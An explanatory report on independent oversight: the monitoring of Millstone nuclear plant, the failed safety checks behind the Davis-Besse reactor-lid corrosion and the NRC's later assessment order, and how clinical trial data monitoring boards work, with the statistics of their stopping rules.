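Jackson asked Beck how anyone could be sure of his firm's objectivity once it worked for the company by choice. Beck replied that the company, the NRC and the public would all get the reports at the same time, which he said gave "absolute assurance". Simultaneous publication does prevent a firm from telling the company one thing and the public another, but the assurance isn't absolute because the firm could still soften what it tells everyone.

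Northeast Nuclear Energy had paid Little Harbor all along, but the new arrangement let the company end the work, which only the NRC could do under the order.

The timing was also awkward. Little Harbor told the NRC on 24 November 1998 that it would support ending its compulsory role, and the company's letter proposing further work followed 15 days later. None of the critics who addressed the commissioners in January accused Little Harbor of trading its opinion for the contract, and its record makes that unlikely. But a bar on future work is meant to ensure that nobody has to ask whether such a trade took place. If regulators waive the bar whenever the company and the overseer get on well, future overseers will have a reason to avoid conflict with the company.

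### Restart and the end of the order

The commissioners authorised Unit 3 on 15 June 1998, and it restarted in July, still under Little Harbor's oversight. The company decided to decommission Unit 1. Unit 2 was still shut when the commissioners met in January 1999 to consider closing the order.

Many residents thought it was too soon. At a meeting in December they had pointed out that the company was about to restart one reactor, refuel another and reorganise its management, cutting the number of managers from about 126 to 58. Some wanted the NRC to suspend the order so that it could bring Little Harbor back more easily. Even Ronald McKeown of Friends of a Safe Millstone, a local group that was generally pleased with the company's progress, wanted an overseer to remain on call.

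A report by the NRC's own Inspector General had criticised how NRC staff handled complaints of harassment at Millstone, including complaints from some of the roughly 100 workers the company had discharged in January 1996. Nancy Burton, speaking for the conservation group Fish Unlimited, presented calls to shut the plant and argued that errors in the NRC's process had affected the restart of Unit 3. Commissioner Edward McGaffigan accepted that the process was flawed but said the case would not have changed his vote on the restart.

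John Markowicz, vice-chairman of Connecticut's Nuclear Energy Advisory Council, thought perhaps 5 per cent of employees were still reluctant to use the company's programme and might now avoid the NRC as well, which would leave Little Harbor as their only way to raise concerns. Lost faith in the NRC may also explain some of the fall in allegations, because workers who distrusted it would take fewer complaints to it. But the fall began months before the Inspector General's report became public, so the report can't explain most of it.

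The commissioners lifted the order on 9 March 1999. Four approved and Jackson dissented in part, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Commission Voting Record* (1999). She accepted that the plant had improved. But the staff had conceded that the new arrangements still had some "fragility", and they seemed to be counting on further outside audits when they recommended lifting the order. Jackson therefore wanted to make those audits binding, through a modified order or a change to the licence, until the reorganisation was complete and the NRC had decided on Unit 2. Commissioner Greta Dicus thought the company had earned the chance to show its commitment voluntarily.

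Jackson had the better argument, because if the audits were part of the case for lifting the order, the company should not have been free to cancel them. The company did keep its promise, and Unit 2 restarted in May 1999.

### The follow-up audit of 2000

Beck and Garde presented their latest findings at a public meeting in Waterford on 17 February 2000 (Nuclear Energy Advisory Council, *Verbatim Proceedings*, 2000). They had spent almost four weeks at the site since October and spoken to more than 80 people, over half of whom had asked to see them. Their main conclusion was that Millstone still had a safety-conscious work environment.

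The employee concerns programme asked everyone who used it why they had not gone to their own manager. The share citing fear of retaliation fell from 5.7 per cent in 1998 to about 2 per cent in 1999, and to zero in the last quarter. By then, the main reason people gave was that they doubted management would resolve the problem. These answers are better evidence than a general survey because they come from people who had a real complaint and had to decide where to take it.

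Other findings were worse. Morale in the maintenance department was very low. Complaints in the category that included harassment and retaliation had risen from two to four a month, although Garde said many were about pay and working conditions. The company had broken up the group responsible for the working environment without making clear who would take over its duties, and Garde agreed that this had left a vacuum. Some employees had stopped raising concerns unrelated to nuclear safety because they expected nothing to happen.

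Susan Perry Luxton, of a local group, the Citizens Regulatory Commission, said this sounded a lot like 1995 and 1996. She also noticed that managers had dealt with several complaints only after Little Harbor stepped in, even though the NRC had lifted the order on the understanding that the company could cope alone. David Collins, an employee who had severely criticized the old management, disagreed. The maintenance workers he had met were angry about things like dragging a toolbox half a mile between units, and he thought managers were now trying to fix the problems.

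Collins was probably right that this was not a return to the old days, since Garde had met only one person who hesitated to raise a nuclear safety concern. But another resident, Joseph Besade, complained that Little Harbor had not met some of the whistleblowers who had lost their jobs. Garde said she had tried to see everyone he named but did not think she had spoken to two of them. Interviews with current staff tend to miss people whom retaliation has already driven out.

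Luxton's point about dependence is harder to dismiss, and Little Harbor's explanation for the new problems supports it. Most of the supervisors had changed since the recovery, and the incidents Little Harbor heard about tended to involve new supervisors who had missed the special training or not absorbed it. In January 1999, a commissioner had asked the company whether its improvements would last after the people who made them left. The company pointed to its well-documented processes, but a year later Little Harbor was telling it to keep repeating the training.

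## Davis-Besse: a review board that missed a corroding reactor

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten a hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel, down to a thin inner lining. Managers at Millstone had ignored overseers who found the problem there, but most of the overseers at Davis-Besse never found the corrosion. Davis-Besse had a company nuclear review board with wide rights to examine records, a quality assurance department and, until 2000, a group of independent safety engineers.

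### How acid ate through the lid

The water in this type of reactor contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. Control rods enter through metal tubes, called nozzles, that pass through the lid. If a nozzle cracks, water seeps out, flashes to steam and leaves boric acid behind. Dry crystals do little harm to hot steel, but a wet solution can corrode it by about 4 inches a year, even when the leak is too small for a plant's instruments to measure. According to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* of September 2002, some NRC staff knew of tests showing this, but most did not.

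In August 2001, after another plant had found dangerous cracks in its nozzles, the NRC asked operators of similar reactors to inspect theirs by the end of the year. FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company (FENOC), which ran Davis-Besse, wanted to wait for a refuelling shutdown planned for the end of March 2002. NRC staff began to prepare an order to close the plant, but then accepted a shutdown on 16 February.

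Workers found the cavity by accident. They were repairing a cracked nozzle from underneath, and when they withdrew their machining tool the nozzle tipped over, though more than six inches of solid steel should have held it in place. The cavity beside it measured 20 to 30 square inches. Only the stainless steel lining, about three-eighths of an inch thick, had been holding back the reactor's water, which it was not designed to do. The lining had bulged slightly and showed signs of cracking, according to *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by GAO (now the Government Accountability Office), which audits federal agencies for Congress. If the lining had burst and the backup systems had also failed, the core would probably have melted.

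Staff had seen warning signs for years. At each refuelling shutdown they pushed a video camera through small holes at the base of the structure around the lid. The NRC task force watched the tapes, which showed a light dusting of boric acid in 1996, with some rust-coloured deposits at one nozzle, and more in 1998, much of it red or brown. In 2000 the staff filming talked of "mountains" of boron, and the camera got stuck in it. Boric acid also kept fouling the air coolers and the radiation monitors' filters while the plant was running.

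The plant had already had a smaller case of acid corrosion in 1998, when acid leaking from a valve dissolved one of the valve's nuts completely and 93 per cent of another. A Davis-Besse engineer presented the lessons at an industry workshop in May 2001. One was that staff had not recognised red-brown deposits as a sign of major corrosion, and his last slide read "May your boric acid always be white!" By then, the reactor's lid had been under red-brown deposits for at least three years.

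How long the cavity took to form is less certain. The NRC noted that a later report by the consultancy Exponent gave a much shorter timeline than FENOC's own analysis. If the corrosion was fast, overseers had less time to find the cavity, but that would not excuse them for missing the deposits.

### Why each check failed

FENOC's managers went through the failures at a meeting with the NRC in August 2002. Lew Myers, the chief operating officer, said the review board met routinely, but typically not at the plant during work such as boric acid inspections, because everyone was too busy with the shutdown. The board was therefore typically absent during the only period when its members could have looked at the lid or watched the cleaning.

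In 2001 the board did note that a leak of reactor coolant was fouling the air coolers. Plant staff already knew that, as the NRC task force pointed out, but nobody knew where the leak was.

FENOC had brought in Darrell Eisenhut to assess the board, and Myers expected to make some changes as a result. He was considering inviting board members to the plant during shutdowns to see how well staff carried out the plant's programmes, and he doubted that many other utilities did this. The next month, FENOC's *Davis-Besse Management and Human Performance Improvement Plan* (2002) listed the board among the groups to strengthen permanently, but gave no details.

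The safety engineers had a clearer chance to help. Cutting large openings in the structure around the lid would have let staff inspect and clean the whole lid. An engineer estimated in 1996 that the camera could reach only 50 to 60 per cent of it. The plant first proposed the openings in 1990, cancelled them in 1992, proposed them again in 1994 and then deferred them at least 11 times, mainly because of cost. Shortly before the 2000 shutdown, managers asked the safety engineers whether they could accept another delay, of two more refuelling cycles. Mario DeStefano, who had worked on FENOC's investigation, told the NRC that the engineers seemed uneasy. They asked whether the work could be done sooner, then agreed to the delay. Jack Grobe, who chaired the NRC's oversight panel, concluded that even this group had "a production focus".

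The company disbanded the group in 2000 and gave its work to the quality assurance department, whose auditors reviewed that year's shutdown and praised engineers for "noteworthy persistence" in cleaning the lid. But workers had removed the cleaning equipment after one day without asking the engineer in charge, and had reinstalled the lid on schedule with deposits still on it. The auditors had relied on a written report and had not looked at the lid, watched the cleaning or seen the tapes.

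Quality staff had done better in 1999, when they told managers that the plant investigated faults poorly and that the same problems kept coming back. "As a senior team we didn't do much with that," Myers said. The plant's ombudsman also apparently never processed a concern about how thoroughly workers had cleaned the lid in 2000.

The checks at Davis-Besse were not independent of each other, so adding more of the same kind might not have helped. Suppose four reviewers each have a 50 per cent chance of missing a fault. If they work separately, all four will miss it about one time in 16, but if they all rely on the same mistaken report, they will all miss it nearly half the time. The reviewers at Davis-Besse depended heavily on what plant staff told them, and many plant staff believed that boric acid on a hot lid would stay dry and harmless.

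The plant also had too few people to question that belief. Between 1991 and 2001, its engineering budget fell by almost 60 per cent after inflation, and the number of engineers fell from 218 to 123. Engineering staff told the NRC task force that some problems were never entered in the system for fixing faults, because whoever reported a problem often had to solve it.

In August 2002, FENOC initially blamed managers who had focused on production and done the minimum that regulations required. The NRC found this analysis too narrow. FENOC then examined operations, engineering, oversight and corporate support separately, and the NRC accepted the wider analysis in July 2003.

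FENOC's staff surveys show the limits of a measure that Millstone had relied on. In January 2002, weeks before the discovery, 89 per cent of respondents said they could raise nuclear or quality concerns without fear of retaliation, up from 73 per cent in 1999. That result may well have been accurate, but people who feel safe raising concerns still can't report a danger they don't recognise. In the August 2002 survey, only 39 per cent agreed that management cared more about resolving such concerns than about cost and schedule.

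### Blame and penalties

The NRC task force concluded that the event was preventable. It blamed FENOC, the industry and the NRC itself, but did not say who deserved the most blame. All three had failed to learn from leaks at other plants. FENOC had also not given safety problems the attention they needed, and the NRC had not put together the information it had about Davis-Besse.

In 1993, a group of companies that owned reactors of this make studied the damage a leaking nozzle could cause. The group predicted that corrosion could continue for six years before the lid fell below code limits, and the industry expected routine inspections to find the leak well before then. The NRC agreed without checking how well plants carried out those inspections. One Davis-Besse engineer told the task force that he had never read the group's report.

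The NRC had its own inspectors at the plant. The senior one learned of the deposits on the lid in spring 2000, but he did not investigate them or tell his supervisor. Managers at the regional office were focusing on other plants with worse records.

GAO was harsher about the regulator. It found that the NRC should have caught the corrosion but had made fewer inspections because it considered FENOC a good performer. GAO also found that the decision to let the plant run until February lacked credibility. The NRC's risk estimate was flawed and too low, yet it still exceeded the level the agency generally accepted. But GAO left out the company's role because criminal inquiries were under way, so its report isn't evidence that the NRC was more to blame. FENOC probably deserves the most blame, because it had the videotapes.

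The criminal case strengthens that view. In January 2006 FENOC agreed to pay $28 million in penalties, restitution and community projects in return for a deferred prosecution, according to the NRC's *2002 Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation Knowledge Management Digest* (2014). The company admitted the government could prove that its employees had knowingly made false representations to the NRC while arguing that the plant was safe to run beyond December 2001. Prosecutors charged three individuals and won convictions against two, David Geisen and Andrew Siemaszko, who each received probation and a fine of a few thousand dollars. The NRC banned four people from the industry for five years, but its licensing board overturned Geisen's ban because the evidence did not show he knew his information was false.

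Separately, the NRC fined FENOC $5.45 million, the largest fine in the agency's history, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Improvements Resulting From Davis-Besse Incident*.

### The 2004 order

The plant stayed shut for two years. In November 2003 FENOC told the NRC the plant was nearly ready to restart. NRC inspectors then found problems the company had missed, and other faults in equipment and operations became obvious without any inspection. The NRC postponed the restart meeting and decided it could not rely on FENOC to assess itself.

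The NRC's *Confirmatory Order Modifying License* (2004), issued on 8 March, required FENOC to hire outside organisations to assess the plant every year for five years. They had to cover four areas:

- operations;
- safety culture, including whether staff felt free to raise concerns;
- the programme for correcting faults;
- engineering.

FENOC had to give the NRC the assessors' names and qualifications, and the scope of their plans, 90 days before each assessment. It had to send the NRC all the results, with plans for dealing with any problems, within 45 days of the assessment's end. FENOC consented to these terms, but the NRC (2004) had said it would issue the order anyway and that the restart depended on it.

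The order gave the NRC less control than it had at Millstone, where it approved the overseer and received reports at the same time as the company. At Davis-Besse the NRC had 90 days to object to an assessor but no formal veto. FENOC also saw the results first. For the first safety culture assessment, the team finished its interviews on 18 November 2004 and presented its findings to managers on 21 December, which started the 45-day reporting period. FENOC sent the report to the NRC on 4 February 2005, 11 weeks after the interviews ended.

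The threat behind the order was weaker too, since Davis-Besse was already running when the assessments began, whereas Millstone's reactors had to stay shut until the company had taken the required steps. But the later timing had an advantage, because pressure to keep to a schedule returns when a plant restarts, and an overseer who leaves at that point will not see how managers respond to it. The Davis-Besse order also covered engineering and operations, which mattered because technical misjudgement had done as much harm there as bad management.

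### What the 20 assessments found

Davis-Besse had four assessments a year from 2004 to 2008, 20 in all. The first engineering team, three consultants and three people from other companies' plants, interviewed 79 people. FENOC's *Submittal of Independent Assessment Report of the Engineering Program Effectiveness* (2004) reports that the team found engineering "generally effective". But the team also found that the plant was slow to finish modifications, that a programme to improve calculations was losing momentum, and that engineering's self-assessments were behind schedule and uneven in quality. The last finding was a bad sign because the plant had restarted only seven months earlier, and the restart had depended on better self-assessment.

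The engineering team had considered management's views when choosing what to examine, and FENOC's engineers and corporate managers had commented on its plan. Some consultation is sensible because outsiders need help finding their way around a plant, but it also lets the company steer them away from its weak spots.

The first safety culture team, in 2004, was blunter. It concluded that the culture had not significantly changed since February 2003 (FENOC's *Resubmittal of Redacted Organizational Safety Culture and Safety Conscious Work Environment*, 2005), when another outside team using the same method had found that none of five features of a good safety culture was yet clearly evident at the plant (*Performance, Safety, and Health Associates' Safety Culture Evaluation of the Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station*, 2003). The 2004 team also judged FENOC's own annual report on safety culture to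 be generally less insightful than the team's findings. This is the best evidence that the order was worthwhile, because without it the NRC might have had only the company's more reassuring account.

After the assessments, FENOC at least committed to changes. In response to the engineering review, it promised to sort through about 550 unclassified requests for engineering changes. After the safety culture review, it presented the results to the whole workforce, planned further surveys and promised to give managers more time to listen to staff. The NRC then sent inspectors to check whether these measures were working (NRC, 2005).

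By 2008 all four teams considered the plant's performance adequate and effective. The NRC agreed that performance had improved over the five years and closed the order in September 2009 (*NRC's Completion of Requirements of 2004 Confirmatory Order Modifying License (2009)*). Its inspectors had reviewed each team's independence, watched some of the work, and assessed safety culture themselves for the first three years. These checks make the improvement more believable but harder to credit to the outside teams, since the plant also had new managers and far more attention from the regulator.

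In 2010, Davis-Besse staff inspected every nozzle on the replacement lid, as the NRC now required, and found flaws in 24 of them. This time they found the flaws before leaking acid had weakened the steel. The NRC let the plant restart but made FENOC replace the lid again in 2011.

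## How data and safety monitoring boards work in clinical trials

Reviewers at Davis-Besse depended heavily on what plant staff told them, but a data and safety monitoring board (DSMB), also called a data monitoring committee, sees clinical trial results that the company running the trial normally agrees not to see. The board can only advise, but until the trial ends, its members know more about whether the treatment works or does harm than the people who decide whether to continue.

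### Why the people running a trial shouldn't see its results

In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign patients to the new treatment or to a control group, which gets a placebo or the usual treatment. If the trial is also blinded, patients and their doctors don't know who is in which group. Doctors still report injuries one at a time, and a few rare reactions are enough by themselves to implicate the drug, but many harms look like ordinary illness. In *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves new medicines, gives the example of a diabetes drug trial. People with diabetes often have heart attacks anyway, so researchers can't tell from a single heart attack whether the drug is responsible and have to compare the two groups.

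Someone has to compare the treatment groups' results while the trial is running, or patients could go on taking a harmful drug for years. The investigators, who treat the patients, could spoil the trial by seeing these results, and so could the sponsor, the company or institution that runs the trial and usually pays for it. For example, an investigator who knows that the drug is doing better may recruit different patients or watch them less carefully.

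A sponsor that has seen interim results can't change the trial without casting doubt on its outcome. Suppose that, halfway through a trial, other researchers show that a new measure of heart damage is better than the one the trial uses, and the sponsor wants to switch. If the sponsor has seen no results, the switch is harmless. If it knows that its drug does better on the new measure, nobody can trust the final result, even if the sponsor chose the measure for good scientific reasons. Statisticians can't correct for the bias because they can't tell how much that knowledge influenced the choice. The FDA also warns that even one well-meaning employee who knows the results might reveal them through facial expressions. A company that doesn't see interim results also avoids possible trouble with securities law.

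Board members see how results compare between treatment groups, but they do not treat patients or manage the study. The people who do those jobs do not see the comparison while the trial is running.

### From the Greenberg Report to current guidance

The US National Heart Institute started its first multi-hospital randomised trials in 1951. According to *Early methodological developments for clinical trials*, the modern era of such trials began with the institute's Coronary Drug Project in the 1960s. In 1967 the Greenberg Report, written by outside advisers, set out how to organise these trials. Some trials already had monitoring committees, but the report introduced the idea of a formal committee to review accumulating data on safety, effectiveness and trial conduct. The advisers reasoned that someone had to watch the results, and that people closely involved in designing and running a trial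 might not be fully objective about them.

For decades, boards oversaw mainly large government trials. Drug companies began to use them more in the 1990s, partly because they were running more trials that counted deaths and working with government agencies that required a board. Researchers had also become more aware of how early looks at the data could bias a trial.

The FDA's 2006 guidance drew on this experience. It consists of recommendations, and a sponsor may use another approach that satisfies the law. In February 2024 the agency published a draft replacement, *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials*. By then smaller trials were using boards, charters had grown longer, and some boards oversaw every trial of a product. The 2006 guidance recommended that members have no continuing financial relationship with the sponsor, and the draft says they should have none with its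 direct competitors either.

The 2006 text says that boards are "rarely, if ever, entirely independent of the sponsor", since the sponsor generally selects the members, defines their task and pays them. The 2024 draft drops this admission, although the sponsor still usually does all three.

In July 2026 the FDA still described the draft as "not final nor is it in effect", so the FDA's 2006 guidance remains the official one. Industry had asked for changes. RAPS, an association of regulatory specialists, reports that the device makers' trade body AdvaMed thought the draft was mainly about drugs and overlooked trials with no control group. The second complaint is not quite fair, because the draft discusses such trials briefly, in a few sentences.

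The main international text is ICH's *Guideline for Good Clinical Practice E6(R3)* (2026). The ICH is a council in which regulators and the drug industry agree on common standards. It adopted the core of this version in January 2025, and the European Union applied it from 23 July 2025, according to CITI Program's *ICH Releases Final Version of E6(R3) Good Clinical Practice Guideline*. The June 2026 edition adds an annex on newer kinds of trial.

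The ICH guideline says only that a sponsor "may consider" setting up a board. Any such board should have relevant expertise, managed conflicts of interest, written procedures and a record of its decisions. The more useful additions concern access to data. Sponsors should write down who may see unblinded data (results that show which treatment each group received), when and for what purpose, and should record every unplanned disclosure and assess whether it damaged the trial. These records let an inspector check whether the trial stayed blinded. *Data Governance* (2025), a presentation by the European Medicines Agency, lists as new the guideline's section on data governance, which covers unblinding and the board's activities.

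### Which trials need a board

US regulations require a board only for emergency research on patients who cannot give consent. Someone who arrives at hospital unconscious cannot weigh the risks, so an independent group must monitor them. Government agencies that fund research often require boards for other trials.

Otherwise the FDA relies on advice. The FDA's 2024 draft "strongly recommends" a board if participants are at risk of death or serious harm, such as a stroke. The 2006 guidance lists other reasons to consider one:

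- early results could make it unethical to continue;
- the treatment is invasive, or earlier work suggests that it may be toxic;
- the participants are children, pregnant women, very elderly or otherwise vulnerable;
- the trial is large, long and spread over many hospitals.

Most clinical studies don't need a board. A two-week trial of a headache pill may be over before a board could meet, and its patients gain little from an early answer. Small first trials in humans usually have no control group, so the investigators already see the results and there is nothing to keep secret from them. The FDA makes exceptions for unusually risky early trials, particularly when the investigator also makes the product. It also suggests that a short but dangerous trial could pause after each group of patients so that a board can review the results.

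Restricting boards to certain trials is sensible because a board costs money and complicates a trial, and experienced members are scarce. But in nearly every case, this leaves the sponsor to decide whether to have a board. An ethics committee can ask why a risky trial has no board, and the 2024 draft says committees should ask whether a trial has one.

### The charter and the members

A board works under a charter, a document that fixes its procedures before any member has seen results. Either the sponsor or the board may draft the charter for the other to accept. The FDA wants everyone to agree to it before the first analysis and ideally before the first patient enrols. The charter should cover how often the board meets, what counts as a quorum, who may attend each part of a meeting, what data the board will get, and how it will decide whether to recommend stopping the trial. Early agreement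 matters because someone who has already seen the data may write rules to fit it.

*Charting the content of data monitoring committee charters for clinical trials* examined 13 charters, all of which protected the confidentiality of interim results and gave the board data on both safety and effectiveness. But two did not make clear who would prepare the statistical reports, and another gave the job to the trial's principal investigators, which risks the bias that a board is supposed to prevent.

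The sponsor, or a steering committee that runs the trial for it, usually appoints the board's members. There can be as few as three. Most are doctors who know the disease, along with at least one statistician, and a high-risk trial may add an ethicist. Some boards also include a person who has the disease but is not in the trial, or a close relative of someone with the disease. Previous experience on a board is most important for the chair.

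Before appointing board members, the sponsor should check for several kinds of conflict of interest. People who own shares in the company have one, and so do investigators in the trial, because knowing the results could affect how they treat patients. The FDA also warns against "intellectual" conflicts. A professor who has argued for years that the drug works may find it hard to read the data fairly, even with no financial stake. Members should also disclose whether they sit on boards for similar or competing products.

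These checks must not be too strict, because the people who know most about a disease have usually worked with someone in the trial. The FDA therefore accepts some past contact, but its test is still stricter than the one in the Millstone order, which did not mention money.

Running a board also takes a lot of administration, and sponsors do much of it. In *A Sponsor's Best Practice and Operating Principles to Manage Data Monitoring Committees*, Birck, Rasmussen and colleagues (2025) describe how their employer, the drug company Novo Nordisk, sets up and manages its boards. They reasonably argue that companies need clearly defined procedures for this, but a board still depends on the company it oversees to appoint and pay its members.

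### One meeting, from data to decision

Before each board meeting, a statistician has to unlock the treatment codes and compare the groups. Traditionally this has been the trial's main statistician, who knows the study best. But that person also advises the sponsor on changes to the trial, and can hardly give neutral advice after seeing which option would favour the drug. The FDA therefore prefers a separate statistician from outside the company who is not involved in running the trial. It acknowledges that the older arrangement has mostly worked well, and that an outsider under contract to the sponsor may feel some of the same pressure as an employee.

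The separate statistician presents the analysis but is not a member of the board, which has its own statistician to question the work. The data also have to be recent, because a board looking at six-month-old figures may approve a trial that has since become dangerous. *Data and Safety Monitoring Board Best Practices in Clinical Trials* suggests a fixed deadline for delivering the data, such as seven days after the cut-off date.

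The meeting usually starts with an open session, which the sponsor and investigators can attend. The discussion covers matters that don't reveal which treatment is ahead, such as recruitment, dropouts, missing records and late data. The sponsor can also tell the board about results from other trials. In this session, the board learns things about the study that only insiders know, such as one hospital's trouble collecting blood samples.

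The sponsor and investigators then leave. In the closed session, the board and the separate statistician compare deaths, injuries and benefits in the two groups. Printed reports often call the groups A and B in case someone loses a copy. In one trial of psychological treatments, described in *Study protocol for an adaptive, multi-arm, multi-stage (MAMS) randomised controlled trial*, the statistician separately sends the key that identifies the groups.

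The FDA rightly holds that the board should be able to find out which group took the drug. If this were kept from the board, the statistician would sometimes have to label the groups differently for side effects and for benefits, and the board could then no longer weigh one against the other, which is its most important job. Some people argue that the board should never get the key, because members who don't know which group took the drug can't favour it. Ten of the 13 charters gave the board access to unblinded data.

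The board then usually recommends continuing the trial as planned, in which case its report to the sponsor can be a single sentence. It may instead recommend stopping the trial, pausing enrolment, lowering the dose, excluding patients at special risk or warning participants about a new danger. If it recommends a change, it should give its reasons and only as much data as the sponsor needs to decide, so that the trial can stay blind if it continues.

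Some trials release even less. In a trial of stopping antibiotics in patients with viral infections, described in *Antibiotic therapy in viral airway infections (ATHENIAN)*, the steering committee learns only whether the board recommends continuing. The board meets after 40, 100 and 200 patients have completed the trial. It held its first two meetings in May 2023 and October 2025, and recommended continuing both times. The 29-month gap shows that slow recruitment delays oversight when meetings depend only on patient numbers. A charter can avoid this by also setting a maximum time between meetings.

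The board keeps separate minutes of the open and closed sessions. The closed minutes record the comparison of the treatment groups and the board's reasoning, and they generally stay within the board until the trial ends. Meanwhile, the sponsor decides whether to accept the board's recommendation.

### How repeated looks create false positives

A board that checks the data often will find harm or benefit sooner, but it will also see more patterns that are due to chance. Researchers conventionally accept a 5 per cent risk of a false positive, so one in 20 trials of a useless drug will seem to show an effect. That figure assumes the data are tested only once, at the end of the trial.

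Suppose instead that the board tests the data five times and stops the trial the first time a result passes the usual 5 per cent test. The risk of at least one false positive is then about 14 per cent. It would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent, if the five tests were independent, but each test includes all the data from the earlier ones. Simulations in *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing* show the same pattern, with a risk above 8 per cent for two tests and above 11 per cent for four.

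Statisticians keep the total risk at 5 per cent by requiring stronger evidence than usual at some or all of the looks. They measure the evidence in standard errors. One standard error is roughly the difference that chance alone typically produces, and an ordinary 5 per cent test requires a difference of at least 1.96 standard errors.

The best-known rule, from the statisticians Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming, sets a very high threshold at first and lowers it as data accumulate. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* gives the threshold as a constant divided by the square root of the amount of information so far. For five equally spaced looks and a total risk of 5 per cent, the threshold at look *k* is 2.04 × √(5/*k*) standard errors, or 4.56, 3.23, 2.63, 2.28 and 2.04 at successive looks.

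### The boundaries in an invented trial

A hypothetical trial compares a heart drug with a placebo in two groups of equal size. The board reviews the data after every 100 deaths, up to 500. If the drug has no effect, each death is equally likely to occur in either group, and the standard error of the difference in deaths is about the square root of the total, which is 10 after 100 deaths and 20 after 400. The table shows the smallest difference in the drug's favor that would let the board declare a benefit.

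| Look | Total deaths | O'Brien–Fleming threshold (standard errors) | Deaths needed, placebo–drug | Deaths needed under an ordinary 5% test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4.56 | 73–27 | 60–40 |
| 2 | 200 | 3.23 | 123–77 | 114–86 |
| 3 | 300 | 2.63 | 173–127 | 167–133 |
| 4 | 400 | 2.28 | 223–177 | 220–180 |
| 5 | 500 | 2.04 | 273–227 | 272–228 |

In this trial, the rule is that the placebo group must have at least 46 more deaths than the drug group at every look. That gap is overwhelming when there have been 100 deaths in total, but fairly modest when there have been 500. At the final look, the rule is barely stricter than an ordinary test, requiring a gap only one death larger.

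Suppose the first look finds 62 deaths on the placebo and 38 on the drug. The difference of 24 is 2.4 standard errors, which would be statistically significant in an ordinary test but is far below the threshold of 4.56 for this look, so the board recommends continuing. By the third look, the count is 175 to 125. The difference of 50 is 2.89 standard errors, above that look's threshold of 2.63, so the board would normally recommend stopping the trial at 300 deaths instead of continuing to 500.

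Between those two looks, 113 patients died on the placebo and 87 on the drug. At the first look, the board could not know that the drug's lead would last, since a useless drug would produce a gap that wide, in one direction or the other, about one time in 50. If boards stopped trials whenever they saw such a gap, doctors would prescribe more drugs that don't work to later patients. The strict rule protects those patients at some risk to the people in the trial, which is a real ethical drawback.

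Other rules balance the two differently. *Essential statistical principles of clinical trials of pain treatments* compares O'Brien–Fleming with two of them. Stuart Pocock's rule uses the same threshold at every look, about 2.41 standard errors for five looks. In the invented trial, it would allow stopping at the first look if the deaths were split 63 to 37, but would require a split of 277 to 223 at the last. The Haybittle–Peto rule requires about three standard errors at each early look and uses an ordinary or nearly ordinary test at the end.

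O'Brien–Fleming suits most trials that count deaths, because it allows an early stop only when the evidence is extreme and barely changes the significance threshold for the final test. It also requires few extra patients. In a trial of when to start dialysis in intensive care, described in *Comparison of two strategies for initiating renal replacement therapy*, planning three analyses under this approach raised the number of patients needed from 546 to 560.

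### Judgement and futility

The thresholds are only guidelines for the board. If a drug passes the threshold for preventing deaths but a worrying number of patients develop liver damage, the board may want more data before it recommends stopping the trial. The FDA expects sponsors to tell boards to use their own judgement in such cases. Stopping a trial for benefit before the drug reaches the threshold is a harder mistake to correct, because the 5 per cent guarantee no longer holds and regulators may not know how to interpret the result.

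A board can also recommend stopping because the trial is futile, meaning it is very unlikely to show a benefit even if it runs to the end. If deaths in the invented trial were split 200 to 200 after the fourth look, the last 100 would have to split 73 to 27 for the drug to succeed. Continuing would expose patients to side effects for almost no chance of a useful answer. Stopping for futility risks a false negative, since a drug that works slowly may look useless at first.

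### Why boards accept weaker evidence of harm

Suppose the numbers at the first look had been reversed, with 62 deaths on the drug and 38 on the placebo. The evidence would be just as strong, at 2.4 standard errors, but a board that would have continued when the drug was ahead might well recommend stopping. Both the 2006 guidance and the 2024 draft say it is usually appropriate to demand less proof of harm than of benefit.

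This is because the two conclusions lead to different decisions. Doctors need to be confident that a new drug works before they recommend it, because many people may take it for years, but serious doubt is enough to keep it off the market. Continuing the trial until the harm is certain would mean more deaths among volunteers to settle a question that matters little once nobody intends to use the drug.

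A lower standard produces more false alarms. A board may compare dozens of side effects, and if it tested 20 unrelated ones at the 5 per cent level, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 64 per cent. The board therefore has to ask whether a difference makes medical sense, whether it persists at the next review and whether other trials have found it. Researchers can plan for dangers they foresee. A large trial of hormone replacement therapy, for example, had a specific plan for detecting extra cases of breast cancer.

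Boards sometimes need stronger evidence of harm before recommending that a trial stop, particularly when the drug also seems to save lives. If a drug prevents 50 deaths and may cause 10 strokes, stopping too early could do more damage than continuing. The FDA wants boards to see data on effectiveness even when their main concern is safety, because a board that sees only injuries will tend to recommend stopping trials of drugs that are worth their risks.

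### Why sponsors usually comply

The board advises the sponsor, which makes the final decision. The FDA says it will "rarely, if ever" tell a sponsor which decision to make. FDA staff also generally stay blind to interim results so that they can judge proposed changes to the trial without bias. While the trial is running, the agency therefore usually can't check for itself whether the board's advice is right.

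A sponsor that wants to ignore its monitoring board still faces several obstacles. The most immediate is the ethics committee, called an institutional review board in the United States, which must approve the trial before it starts and can withdraw its approval later. The committee is poorly placed to discover harm itself, because it usually sees only blinded data and a large trial may have a separate committee for each hospital. It can act on the monitoring board's recommendation, but it normally depends on investigators or the sponsor to pass that recommendation on.

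The FDA has stronger powers than the board. It can order a trial halted, and it decides whether the company may sell the product. If a board's recommendation concerns a serious and unexpected harm, the sponsor must investigate whether it has to report the harm to the agency. After the trial, the FDA may ask for the board's records, including the closed minutes, and for the data behind each interim analysis. A company that rejected a warning would then have to defend its decision to the regulators judging its drug, which is probably the most effective pressure on a company seeking approval.

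However, the reporting duty depends on the sponsor's own judgment. Under the FDA's 2024 draft, the sponsor must report a harm if it concludes there is a reasonable possibility that the drug caused it, so a sponsor that disagrees with its board about the cause could decide there is nothing to report. The FDA recommends that sponsors tell it about every safety recommendation their boards make, but this is not binding, and a sponsor that disagrees with its board may be the least likely to comply. A simple fix would be to require sponsors to notify the FDA whenever they reject a board's safety advice.

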